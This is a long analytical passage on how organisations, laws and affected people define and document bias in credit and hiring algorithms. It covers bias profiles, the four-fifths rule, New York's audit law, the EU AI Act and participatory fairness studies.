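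An agreement reached before release can become outdated. In *On Adaptive Fairness in Software Systems*, Farahani, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) argue that teams can't capture every fairness requirement in advance, because circumstances and people's views of fairness change. They imagine an online supermarket during a pandemic that starts by giving all shoppers equal access to items. When queues grow, the supermarket gives older shoppers priority between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. on working days. When stocks run low, it limits everyone to 20 items. Then the government requires it to sell health-related items without restriction, which conflicts with both of the new rules.

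Farahani and colleagues write each detailed requirement as a triple (s, p, r) so that software can track such conflicts. The triple records the stakeholders (s), the policy (p), which is made up of conditions and actions, and the resources the policy uses (r). If two policies use the same resource, the software treats them as a possible conflict.

The supermarket can enforce the older shoppers' priority by removing items from younger shoppers' baskets or by redirecting those shoppers out of the system. Farahani and colleagues judge redirection safer because it doesn't affect the orders that the rule on health-related items depends on. But a 40-year-old who is redirected can't buy medicine either. Comparing the resources each action affects doesn't reveal this conflict, so someone still has to check how each action affects people.

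The example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it, and Farahani and colleagues leave the method of adaptation for later work. They also warn that a rule can be fair in the short term but discriminatory in the long term, and that the number of possible interactions grows quickly as teams add requirements.

A lender has good reason to revisit its definition of bias. If interest rates rise, for instance, more borrowers may default, and approval becomes less beneficial for applicants near the cut-off. Letting software change the definition by itself would be risky, because a system that can adjust its own tolerance can always pass the test. The software could alert the lender to the change in conditions and leave the decision to the people who wrote the definition.

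### From datasheets to bias profiles

Requirements specify what developers should build, but the lender also needs a record of what it chose and why. Researchers proposed two widely known formats for such records in the late 2010s. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) introduced datasheets, which are questionnaires for dataset creators. They include questions about how the data identify groups, such as by age or gender, and how large each group is. Datasheets don't cover which groups a lender should compare or which outcome is good for borrowers, because one dataset can serve many applications.

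*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short document, called a model card, to accompany a trained model. The card gives results for separate groups and combinations of groups, and has room for the reasons for choosing the groups, metrics and decision thresholds. This covers much of the bias definition, but the card has no standard entry for which group is privileged, whom the outcome is good for, the tolerance, or who made these choices.

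Barocas and colleagues (2021) argue that evaluators should document their choices and the considerations and trade-offs behind them, because others need this information to interpret the results. The larger lender's ratio of 0.93 is less reassuring once a reader knows that the lender combined groups B and C. If the record also gave the reason, such as too few applicants in C, the reader could judge whether combining the groups was justified.

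In January 2025, the international engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7003-2024, a free standard that applies the idea to a system's whole life (IEEE, 2025). Its stated purpose is to let developers define, measure and communicate how a system uses bias, and show users and regulators that they followed good practice.

The standard centres on a document called the bias profile. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025), the profile tracks decisions about identifying bias, assessing risks and reducing harm, from design until the system goes out of use. Developers identify the people who influence the system and the people it affects. They check that the data represent these people, record what they included or excluded, and watch for changes after release. None of the five steps in the summary prescribes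 particular groups, a metric or a tolerance, so two lenders could follow all of them and still define bias differently.

IEEE's working group distinguishes harmful bias from productive bias, which developers use intentionally to improve a system's decisions. A lender, for example, wants its model to favour people who will repay. But if a form lets developers label a difference as intended, the label can end discussion of that difference.

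*Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, by Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, adapts a method from safety engineering in which analysts list what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. In the paper's hiring case, the model gives higher scores to candidates from prestigious universities. The three analysts, who also co-wrote the paper, recorded this but rated its impact and risk as "none" because the employer wanted those candidates, so they planned no correction. Yet access to such universities may itself be unequal, and the employer's intention doesn't change who is turned down. Because the analysts recorded their decision, an outsider can at least see it and object.

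*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) uses a term similar to "bias profile". It proposes a Data Bias Profile to document biases in a dataset quantitatively. This profile would help the lender describe problems in its records, but would not help it decide for whom a loan is good.

### A completed record for the lender

Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, in *Fair Enough?*, list eight questions that anyone who asks for a fair algorithm has left open. Most of the researchers work in the data and AI office of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, though they write in their own name. In short, the questions are:

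1. Which groups need protection in this case?
2. Should developers collect sensitive data solely to check for discrimination?
3. How should they group people, for example by age?
4. Which combinations of attributes should they check?
5. Should they look for every direct and indirect effect of a sensitive attribute, and may they use one openly to prevent indirect discrimination?
6. Which attributes are legitimate to use even if they disadvantage a group?
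7. What does a gap in a metric prove about unjust discrimination?
8. How far can they rely on assumptions about causes?

Regoli and colleagues regard most of these as questions for society and think the field isn't mature enough to put fairness into practice. They have a point, since writing down a choice of groups doesn't make it legitimate. But a lender that already approves and refuses people has answered several of these questions, perhaps without meaning to. A written record shows what the lender decided and who made each decision.

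None of the eight questions asks who benefits from the outcome, which Ramadan and colleagues' list omits too. The following invented record includes it.

| Entry | The lender's decision |
| --- | --- |
| Who decided | The head of credit, a compliance lawyer and two advisers from a debt charity. A data scientist explained the metrics but had no vote. |
| Date | 12 January 2026, before anyone calculated a gap |
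| Groups and cut-offs | Men and women. Ages under 25, 25 to 39, 40 to 59, and 60 or over. |
| Presumed privileged | Men, and applicants aged 40 to 59. Gaps in either direction count. |
| Positive outcome, and for whom | Approval, for applicants who would repay. For those who would default, approval is a harm. |
| Attributes the model may use | Income, existing debts and repayment history |
| Ground truth | No payment more than 90 days late in the first year. For refused applicants, credit-bureau records of loans from other lenders. |
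| Metrics | The gap in approval rates among applicants who would repay, and separately among those who would default |
| Tolerance | 10 percentage points on each metric, with at least 100 people from each group in the comparison |
| Options rejected, and why | Equal approval rates for all applicants, because this counts a loan that ends in default as a benefit. A single age cut at 40, because it can hide disadvantages to the youngest and oldest. Combinations of sex and age, because 400 applicants would average only 50 per group. |
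| Left open | Nationality, because the lender has no data on it |
| If a gap is too large | The head of credit changes the model or gives written reasons within 30 days |
| Review date | 12 January 2027, or earlier if the loans, the applicants or the law change |

The model passed under the rewritten requirement, but the entry on who benefits requires the lender to also count the model's 30-point gap among people who would default. That gap is three times the tolerance, so the model now fails. The gap disadvantages the group that the lender presumed to be privileged.

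Testing two metrics at once isn't necessarily too strict. Regoli and colleagues point out that a model may be able to keep the gaps small on several metrics, even though most metrics can't all show perfect parity at the same time.

Other entries show what the lender can't yet do. If its 400 applicants were spread evenly over the four age bands, each band would have only about 50 creditworthy people, so the lender would need more applicants before it could compare the bands. The ground truth is also incomplete, because a credit bureau has no repayment data on people whom every lender refused. The lender could fill that gap by approving some refused applicants at random, but 150 of the 170 people it refused would default, so nearly nine in ten of those loans would cause the harm that the record is meant to limit.

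The permitted attributes follow a suggestion by Regoli and colleagues that a lender can list the only attributes a model may use, rather than those it may not, and accept whatever differences between groups result. This record allows those differences only up to the tolerance, because an income rule that looks neutral can still exclude most good payers in one group, as it did in the South.

### Whether such records change decisions

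None of these proposals comes with evidence that a written requirement or record changed an organisation's decision. Curto and Comim say that nobody has yet validated their process in practice. Ferrara and colleagues tested whether ReFair finds the attributes in its catalogue, but they did not test whether developers act on them. IEEE's working group calls its standard easy to understand and universally applicable, but its announcement gives no results from organisations that have used the standard.

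Broccia and colleagues asked potential users about their method in two focus groups with 12 academics. The participants watched a presentation instead of analysing a system themselves, and 58% had only basic knowledge of fairness or none. They found the method clear and useful, though one objected that ratings of likelihood and impact are subjective. This feedback on a prototype can't show what an employer would do with the completed table.

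In the replica of the Ontario college's system, one correction method widened or narrowed the gap depending on which students the program marked as disadvantaged. This is some indirect evidence that an entry in a record can change who gets a favourable prediction, if software acts on it. But the experiment didn't test whether a form would have led anyone to choose the right group.

The main objection to these records is that they become paperwork. Curto and Comim acknowledge that companies may see their process as overhead, or use participation to legitimize decisions they have already made. They propose publishing the objectives, asking participants whether they were satisfied, and counting participation as effective only if the system meets its objectives. In response to the concern about overhead, they cite a survey in which 63% of technology workers wanted more time and resources to think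 about the effects of their work, but filling in a long form could use up that time.

Regoli and colleagues warn of fairwashing, in which an organisation picks a convenient method to make a system look ethical. A company could also use fairness hacking and then write a flawless record to justify the score it chose. Writing and dating the record before the measurement makes this harder, if someone outside the project can verify the date.

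DLA Piper offers to help clients build a "robust bias profile" and also sells privileged bias testing, which is covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. A company could therefore publish an account of its careful process while withholding unfavourable results.

The lender's record only partly guards against this. It requires the head of credit to respond to a gap of 30 points, but written reasons are enough. Even a carefully completed record is just paperwork if the head of credit gives reasons every year and never changes the model.

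## Laws and standards that fix the groups or the outcome

The lender chose every entry in its record and could have chosen differently. A law can fix some of those entries and set a penalty for not complying. Three legal texts differ greatly in how much of the definition of bias they fix.

| | US selection guidelines (1978) | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act (2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
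| Covers | Hiring, promotion and similar procedures | Some automated hiring and promotion tools | High-risk AI, including credit scoring and recruitment |
| Groups | Sex; five racial and ethnic groups | Sex; seven racial and ethnic groups; combinations | No list |
| Reference group | The one with the highest selection rate | The one with the highest selection or scoring rate | Left open |
| Positive outcome | Selection | Moving forward, getting a classification, or scoring above the median | Left open |
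| Metric | Ratio of rates | Ratio of rates | Left open |
| Tolerance | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | None | None |
| Who calculates | The employer | An independent auditor | Mainly the system's provider |

### The four-fifths rule

Four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978 to tell employers how to check their tests and other ways of choosing staff. The guidelines' four-fifths rule compares each listed group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, and the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

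The group with the highest selection rate is the reference, so nobody has to name a privileged group in advance. If a company hires 30% of the women who apply and 20% of the men, women are the reference and the men's ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. The company can't miss the gap by assuming the wrong group is ahead.

The Code of Federal Regulations allows exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. A gap of less than a fifth can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, because the group that did best may simply have been lucky. Suppose six groups have 50 applicants each, and every applicant has the same 30% chance of a job. More than nine times in ten, at least one group will fall below four-fifths of the top group's rate.

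The employer checks the whole selection process first, and the agencies usually examine the separate steps only if the overall result shows adverse impact. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of another pass a written test, and 50% and 80% of those who remain then pass the interviews. Both groups end up with a hiring rate of 40%, so the agencies would normally not examine the test, although the second group's pass rate on it is only about 0.63 times the first's. The guidelines define selection as the positive outcome, but the result still depends on whether the employer counts passing the test or being hired as selection.

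Failing the 80% rule doesn't settle whether a procedure is illegal, because the employer can defend it by showing that it identifies people who can do the job. Technical papers sometimes miss this. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023) write in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* that US law defines a system as unfair if its disparate impact is below 80%. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*).

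### New York's formula for hiring tools

New York City requires some employers to publish the ratio. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among candidates in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

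The city's categories come from the EEO-1, a workforce report that larger private employers file with the EEOC. The 1978 list counts Pacific Islanders as Asian, while the city's list gives Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders their own category and adds one for people of two or more races. But auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so audits often report no ratio for the smallest groups.

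If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward or receives a given classification. The law doesn't require the classification to be good for the candidate, so a label such as "likely to leave within a year" could count as a selection. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the sample median. In both cases, the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio, for which the law sets no minimum.

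The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview. That ratio is 0.25, and the published audit would not show it.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit.

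### What employers and inspectors did

The text of a law is good evidence of what employers must calculate, but checking whether they do it requires looking at employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early search for the audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, that search had found only 13 separate reports. The title refers to how hard that number is to interpret. A company with no audit may be breaking the law or may have decided that its tool isn't covered, and an outsider can't tell which.

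Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and collected 44 reports, published up to early November 2024, containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies, while more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover all such software, so comparing the two percentages overstates the shortfall in audits.

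Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study's finding that 96% of its 386 ratios were above 0.8, because the remaining 4% is about 15 ratios, enough for each of its 13 reports to contain one. In the larger study, all the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women alone. Comparisons that include race involve more and smaller groups, so chance probably accounts for some of the low ratios.

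Auditors also disagreed about which groups could be the reference group. Dividing by the highest rate can never give more than 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because of this disagreement. For example, an auditor might exclude a very small group when looking for the highest rate but still report that group's ratio.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all *x* of these applicants belonged to one group:

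selected / (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) / (applicants + *x*)

Suppose the top group's rate is 50%, and 40 of another group's 100 known applicants advance, giving that group a ratio of 0.8. Suppose also that 50 more applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 belonged to this group, its true rate could be anywhere from 40/150, if none of them advanced, to 90/150, if all of them did, and its ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. If the applicants of unknown race were instead spread across the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

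Some audits don't measure how a tool treats real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records, and one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's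 recommendations.

The law has still led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. This may or may not help applicants, because human recruiters don't have to publish impact ratios.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The 1978 guidelines may not last much longer. They are part of the law on disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group, even if no one intended it. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end this kind of liability wherever possible. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

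The most far-reaching step is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June. It concerns Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, which sets out three steps:

1. The complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
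2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Office of Legal Counsel keeps the steps but makes them much easier for employers to satisfy. An employer would only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. A gap between groups would count as evidence of intentional discrimination rather than as a wrong in itself.

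The Office of Legal Counsel argues that employers who fear a bad ratio will take race into account to improve it. The opinion's main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. The office also calls categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary.

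The first argument has some force. The four-fifths rule divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and an employer who treats six small groups alike will usually see one of them fail. But the guidelines make an exception for small numbers, and a low ratio can lead an employer to replace a bad test. The objection to the categories is also reasonable, though an employer could meet it by comparing smaller groups rather than giving up the comparison.

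Former agency leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions over many years have allowed both kinds of discrimination claim. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that they criticise the opinion for relying on a 2009 concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion does not bind courts, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion does not cover age discrimination, which falls under another statute.

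The federal agencies are nevertheless acting on it. The law firm NT Lakis reports that the government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its rules, effective 31 July 2026. In October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The EEOC sent its plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines themselves to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its timetable had projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

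Rescission would remove the EEOC's ratio and list of groups but would not end employers' liability. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue under the statute, and that courts might continue to treat the guidelines' methods as persuasive. Employers would have less official guidance on how large a gap is too large.

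New York City's law takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal report that the EEOC wants to abolish. ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) reported the proposal in July. If the EEO-1 ends, employers could argue about which groups the city's audits must still include. Colorado's reporting law avoids this problem by requiring employers to use the EEO-1 format as it stood on 1 March 2026, even if the federal report ends, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*.

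### Bias as a lack of neutrality

For language models, the federal government has adopted a definition of bias that doesn't compare groups. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of such an ideology.

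For the chatbot that warns women more often than men about large loans, an evaluator using a group definition would start from the difference in warnings. Under the order, that difference doesn't count as bias by itself, and the evaluator would ask whether the developer had built in an ideological judgement. A developer who adjusted the model to warn both sexes equally might even come under suspicion, because the order describes manipulating how models represent race and sex as a problem.

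This avoids choosing groups, but somebody still has to decide which answers are neutral. The order applies to what agencies buy, so it doesn't define bias for a bank or an employer.

### What the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU AI Act applies to lenders and employers because it classes credit scoring and recruitment systems as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. It may use specially protected data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

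Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't list groups, so a provider has to look to other laws and to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose prohibited grounds of discrimination include sex, ethnic origin, disability, age and property. Property is a difficult ground for lenders because they usually need to consider what applicants own. The provider's technical documentation must include the metrics it used for potentially discriminatory impacts, but the Act doesn't specify which metrics to use or how large a gap is acceptable. A lender that uses a credit-scoring system must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use and name the groups it is likely to affect, so the provider and the lender together choose most of the definition of bias.

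The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The text can therefore show what EU legislators want, but there is not yet any practice under these duties to compare it with.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a technical standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which could supply some of the missing detail. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The European Commission wanted the Act's standards by April 2025, and their lateness was one reason for the postponement. If the bias standard resembles IEEE 7003, which prescribes a process, providers will still choose the groups and the tolerance themselves.

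Waller and colleagues argued, while the Act was still a proposal, that discrimination in EU law depends heavily on context and can't easily be reduced to metrics, which helps explain this vagueness. They mention conditional demographic disparity, a measure other researchers designed to fit the law more closely. It compares a group's share of refusals with its share of approvals among people who are alike in some relevant way. Suppose the lender's two districts, North and South, were two ethnic groups. The South has 80 of the 100 refusals and 20 of the 100 approvals, but the gap disappears among people with the same kind of income. A court would have to decide whether income is a legitimate basis for comparison, and it might decide differently for a loan and for a job.

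### Should a law define bias?

A good reason to prefer a definition made in public is that voters can remove a city councillor but not a lender's head of credit, though in practice the public's influence is limited. Federal agencies wrote the four-fifths rule, and a later administration can withdraw it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and colleagues, which found that industry lobbying narrowed the range of tools covered by New York's rules and helped limit the audits to race and sex. Still, the city had to publish its draft rules and take comments, which no employer has to do with its own definition.

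A shared definition also lets outsiders compare companies. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits in one dataset only because the auditors had to use roughly the same groups and the same ratio. The mistakes over reference groups weaken the comparison, but a standard form with a worked example would prevent most of them. Inspectors benefit too. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential problems because the law specifies what a summary must contain, whereas a regulator under the AI Act will have to argue about whether an examination of bias was good enough. But a precise rule is of little use without careful inspection, and the inspectors enforcing the law had overlooked 16 of those 17 problems.

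The most serious objection is that bias against unlisted groups goes unmeasured. A tool that rejected everyone who needed extra time could have perfect ratios under Local Law 144, because the audit doesn't cover disability. It doesn't cover age or pregnancy either. Legislators could add age fairly easily, though they would have to choose the cut-offs. Disability would be harder to add because it takes many forms, each with few applicants, and people often prefer not to disclose it. Disability data are also becoming scarcer. DLA Piper's *US federal* notes that federal contractors had to stop using the government's disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026.

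New York handles disability case by case. Employers must state in their notice that disabled candidates can ask for another selection process or a reasonable accommodation. This could help those candidates more than a ratio would, but only if they know in advance that the tool will assess them inaccurately.

The other objection is that the law's measures can fit a particular job poorly, as with a median score that has nothing to do with who gets an interview. Defenders can answer that the law sets a minimum and that employers can add the groups and cut-offs that matter for their own jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found that almost none did, and that nearly every audit gave results only for the required categories. Some employers may calculate more than they publish. The National Law Review advises them to analyse their workforce data under lawyer-client privilege, so we can't tell from the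 published audits how many run extra analyses.

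## Studies that ask affected people and mixed teams to define fairness

New York City took public comments on its audit rules, but most people affected by a model's decisions never get a say in how its bias is measured. Researchers have begun to ask such people for their views, usually with a credit model as the example. Lin Luo of the University of Glasgow is the lead author of three of these studies.

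### What 26 potential borrowers chose

For *I think this is fair*, published in its final form in April 2026, Luo's team recruited 30 people in Glasgow with no training in AI and analysed the choices of 26. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that showed the German credit data, a simple model's predictions for 200 applicants, and explanations of eight fairness metrics. They had three tasks:

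1. Choose the attributes that matter for judging whether the model is fair, and rank them.
2. Choose or invent a metric for each attribute, and set a tolerance from 0% to 100%.
3. Reconsider the ranking, since the metrics may conflict.

The participants chose an average of 6.15 of the 20 attributes in the data. AI researchers who use these data usually test only age, sex and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Those three were also the participants' most common choices, with 20 or 21 votes each, but 15 people chose whether the applicant has a telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan.

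Participants chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 of the 128 pairings of an attribute with a metric. Their own metrics, mostly combinations of existing ones, came next with 28, followed by equal opportunity with 20. Nobody chose statistical parity, although it is one of the metrics AI researchers use most.

Twenty people used different metrics for different attributes. One of them chose consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers, a custom metric for the loan's purpose, and conditional statistical parity for sex. Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. In the last task, 10 people changed their priorities, mostly by moving a single attribute.

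Some participants seem to have been choosing columns that the model should ignore, rather than groups that it might disadvantage. One participant dismissed "the whole telephone thing" as nonsense, and others ranked such attributes highly because they are weak predictors of whether a borrower will repay. The 15 votes for the telephone therefore don't necessarily mean that people without one need protection as a group.

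Counterfactual fairness suits someone who wants the model to ignore a particular column. The program calculated it with the simple switching test, which changes only that column in a person's record, so it would miss the car insurer's higher price for red cars. A lender could pass this test for sex by deleting the sex column, even if other columns revealed the applicant's sex.

*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) quotes a participant who nearly spotted this weakness. The participant could still see a difference between age groups, even though changing the age in people's records had little effect on the predictions.

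### How strict the tolerances are

The average tolerance in *I think this is fair* was 3.20% for equalised odds applied to foreign workers and 3.50% for conditional statistical parity applied to dependants. For counterfactual fairness, it was 4.75% when applied to telephones and 6.00% when applied to age. Each average comes from only three to six people. For custom metrics, tolerances ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

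Luo's team describes the common choices as stricter than the 20% in US law and the 10% that many developers accept. The comparison with US law has the same flaw as MODNESS's limit of 0.2, because the four-fifths rule limits a ratio rather than a difference. A 6% tolerance for counterfactual fairness limits something else, the share of applicants whose prediction changes. The participants clearly wanted little unfairness, but how much they would tighten the law can't be worked out from these figures.

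Testing such small tolerances also takes a lot of data. If a lender checks 100 creditworthy men and 100 creditworthy women, a model whose true approval rate is 90% for both groups will exceed a limit of 3.2 points by chance about two times in five. The lender would need roughly 700 of each to reduce that to one time in twenty.

### Criteria that people wrote themselves

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (February 2026), Luo, Ghanta and colleagues gave people more freedom. They asked 18 participants to say in their own words what would make a credit model fair, then explained the eight metrics and helped each participant turn the answer into something a computer could test. The participants wrote 47 criteria.

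| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses attributes | 18 | 12 |

This time, participants could define the groups themselves. The usual coding of the German credit data protects only applicants under 25, so a 70-year-old falls in the privileged group. One participant protected both people under 25 and people over 65. Another protected unskilled workers, and required the model to identify applicants with good credit at the same rate among them as among people in other jobs. Of the 15 criteria that used one existing metric, only two concerned age or sex.

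Statistical parity also reappeared. One participant required that switching an applicant's sex never change the prediction, and that men and women receive good-credit predictions at the same rate. The combination is sensible because comparing the rates can reveal a stand-in for sex that the switching test misses. Only two people combined these metrics, but their choice is a reason not to read too much into the zero in the earlier study.

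Ten of the 18 rules about attributes banned one or more attributes from the model. The other eight were about how much influence an attribute should have. One participant wanted sex and age to have no weight and credit history to have the most. A rule like this needs careful wording, because weights depend on units. In a logistic regression, the type of model used in this study, measuring a loan's length in years instead of months makes its weight 12 times as large without changing any prediction.

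Three of the new metrics did not compare groups. They measured how often the model predicts bad credit for people who have good credit. It is reasonable to want a lender to make few such errors, but their overall rate can't show bias against any particular group.

Banning attributes can also get in the way of measuring bias, which is one statistical reason to collect data on them. One participant asked why a lender would collect data on sex or foreign-worker status if the model won't use it, then allowed that there might be statistical reasons.

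### Who took part and whose answers are missing

The analysis in *I think this is fair* leaves out four of the 30 recruits. They thought a fair model assesses people by their ability to repay, and one wanted everyone to face "the same litmus paper". Luo's team excluded these four because they focused on how to build the model rather than on whether its results disadvantage anyone.

That exclusion makes sense for a study of outcomes, but it removes the people most likely to object to comparing groups at all. Of the 26 participants who remained, 21 (81%) chose sex as an attribute. If none of the four excluded participants would have chosen it, the share of all 30 is 70%. Such opinions were common when Luo and colleagues later included them, with 12 of the 18 participants writing at least one rule about how the model should use attributes.

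The participants weren't typical borrowers either. Of the 30 recruits, 29 had a university degree, only one was over 50, and 16 had never applied for a loan. The 18 people who wrote criteria also came through public postings and a university's social media, and their average age was 31. All three of Luo's studies used the same 1,000 German credit records and the same type of model, so they don't show how far the choices would carry over to hiring or medicine.

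A researcher also sat with every participant and explained the metrics. The researchers avoided giving opinions, but explanations can still influence people. The program in *I think this is fair* listed each metric's strengths and limitations, based partly on feedback from *EARN Fairness*, where nobody had ranked statistical parity first. If the description emphasized statistical parity's weaknesses, it may have discouraged people from choosing that metric.

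When participants wrote their own criteria, the most common kind of rule was a ban on using an attribute. The program couldn't express such bans, so researchers had to write them in code. The participants confirmed the wording, but the study can't show what people would produce on their own.

### The outcome that nobody chose

In both 2026 studies, participants could choose attributes, and later the groups as well, but the positive outcome came with the dataset. The programs treated a prediction of good credit as favourable and calculated the metrics accordingly. Neither study asked which outcome is good for the borrower, so participants had no chance to say that a loan harms a borrower who will default.

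In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) interviewed four parents and eight social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. Using synthetic records based on data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they discussed a model that helps a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. If the model labels a case high risk, the child may get help, but the family may face an investigation and even lose the child.

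One participant wanted the model to prioritise people of colour over white people because they are more likely to need help. Another worried that it would learn to prioritise girls over boys. Both treated the high-risk label as an advantage, but people who worry that too many Black children already end up in foster care would treat it as a burden. The two sides could agree on the metric and the figures and still disagree about which group is privileged.

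Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, tested whether thinking about outcomes changes which metric people prefer. In a laboratory experiment, participants acted as an employment agency that uses a model to assign places in a job-coaching programme. Some participants, selected at random, also had to consider what a place is worth to each job seeker and who deserves one. In the scenario, a job pays twice as much as unemployment benefit, and the agency wastes its money if it coaches someone who won't find work.

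Participants given this guidance chose different metrics from those who weren't. Luo's participants might therefore have chosen differently if they had first put a value on a repaid loan, a default and a refusal. The guidance wasn't neutral, though, because it presented cost-effectiveness as a reason to favour some job seekers over others.

### Different questions, different answers

Cheng and colleagues asked participants about three fairness rules for each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race. Participants favoured equalised odds in 67% of their answers, statistical parity in 43%, and leaving the attribute out of the model in 42%. Support for leaving an attribute out depended on whether it seemed relevant. Six of the 12 participants wanted the model to ignore race, but only two wanted it to ignore the child's age. Several of the others pointed out that very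 young children can't tell anyone what is happening to them.

For each rule, participants gave the same answer for about 88% of the attributes. But in *I think this is fair*, most people switched metrics from one attribute to the next. The question format probably explains part of the difference. Cheng's participants answered yes or no to one rule at a time, whereas Luo's could choose from eight metrics for each attribute or invent their own.

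Even yes-or-no answers were hard to interpret. Some people thought the question was whether equal rates are enough to make a model fair. Others thought it was whether a fair model must have equal rates, and others whether someone should force the model to produce them. One participant thought equal rates were ideal but answered no because, in their view, a fair model doesn't need them.

*Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), a survey on hiring, has the same wording problem. It asks whether respondents agree with using "Equal Ratio as a criterion of fairness", which fits all three interpretations.

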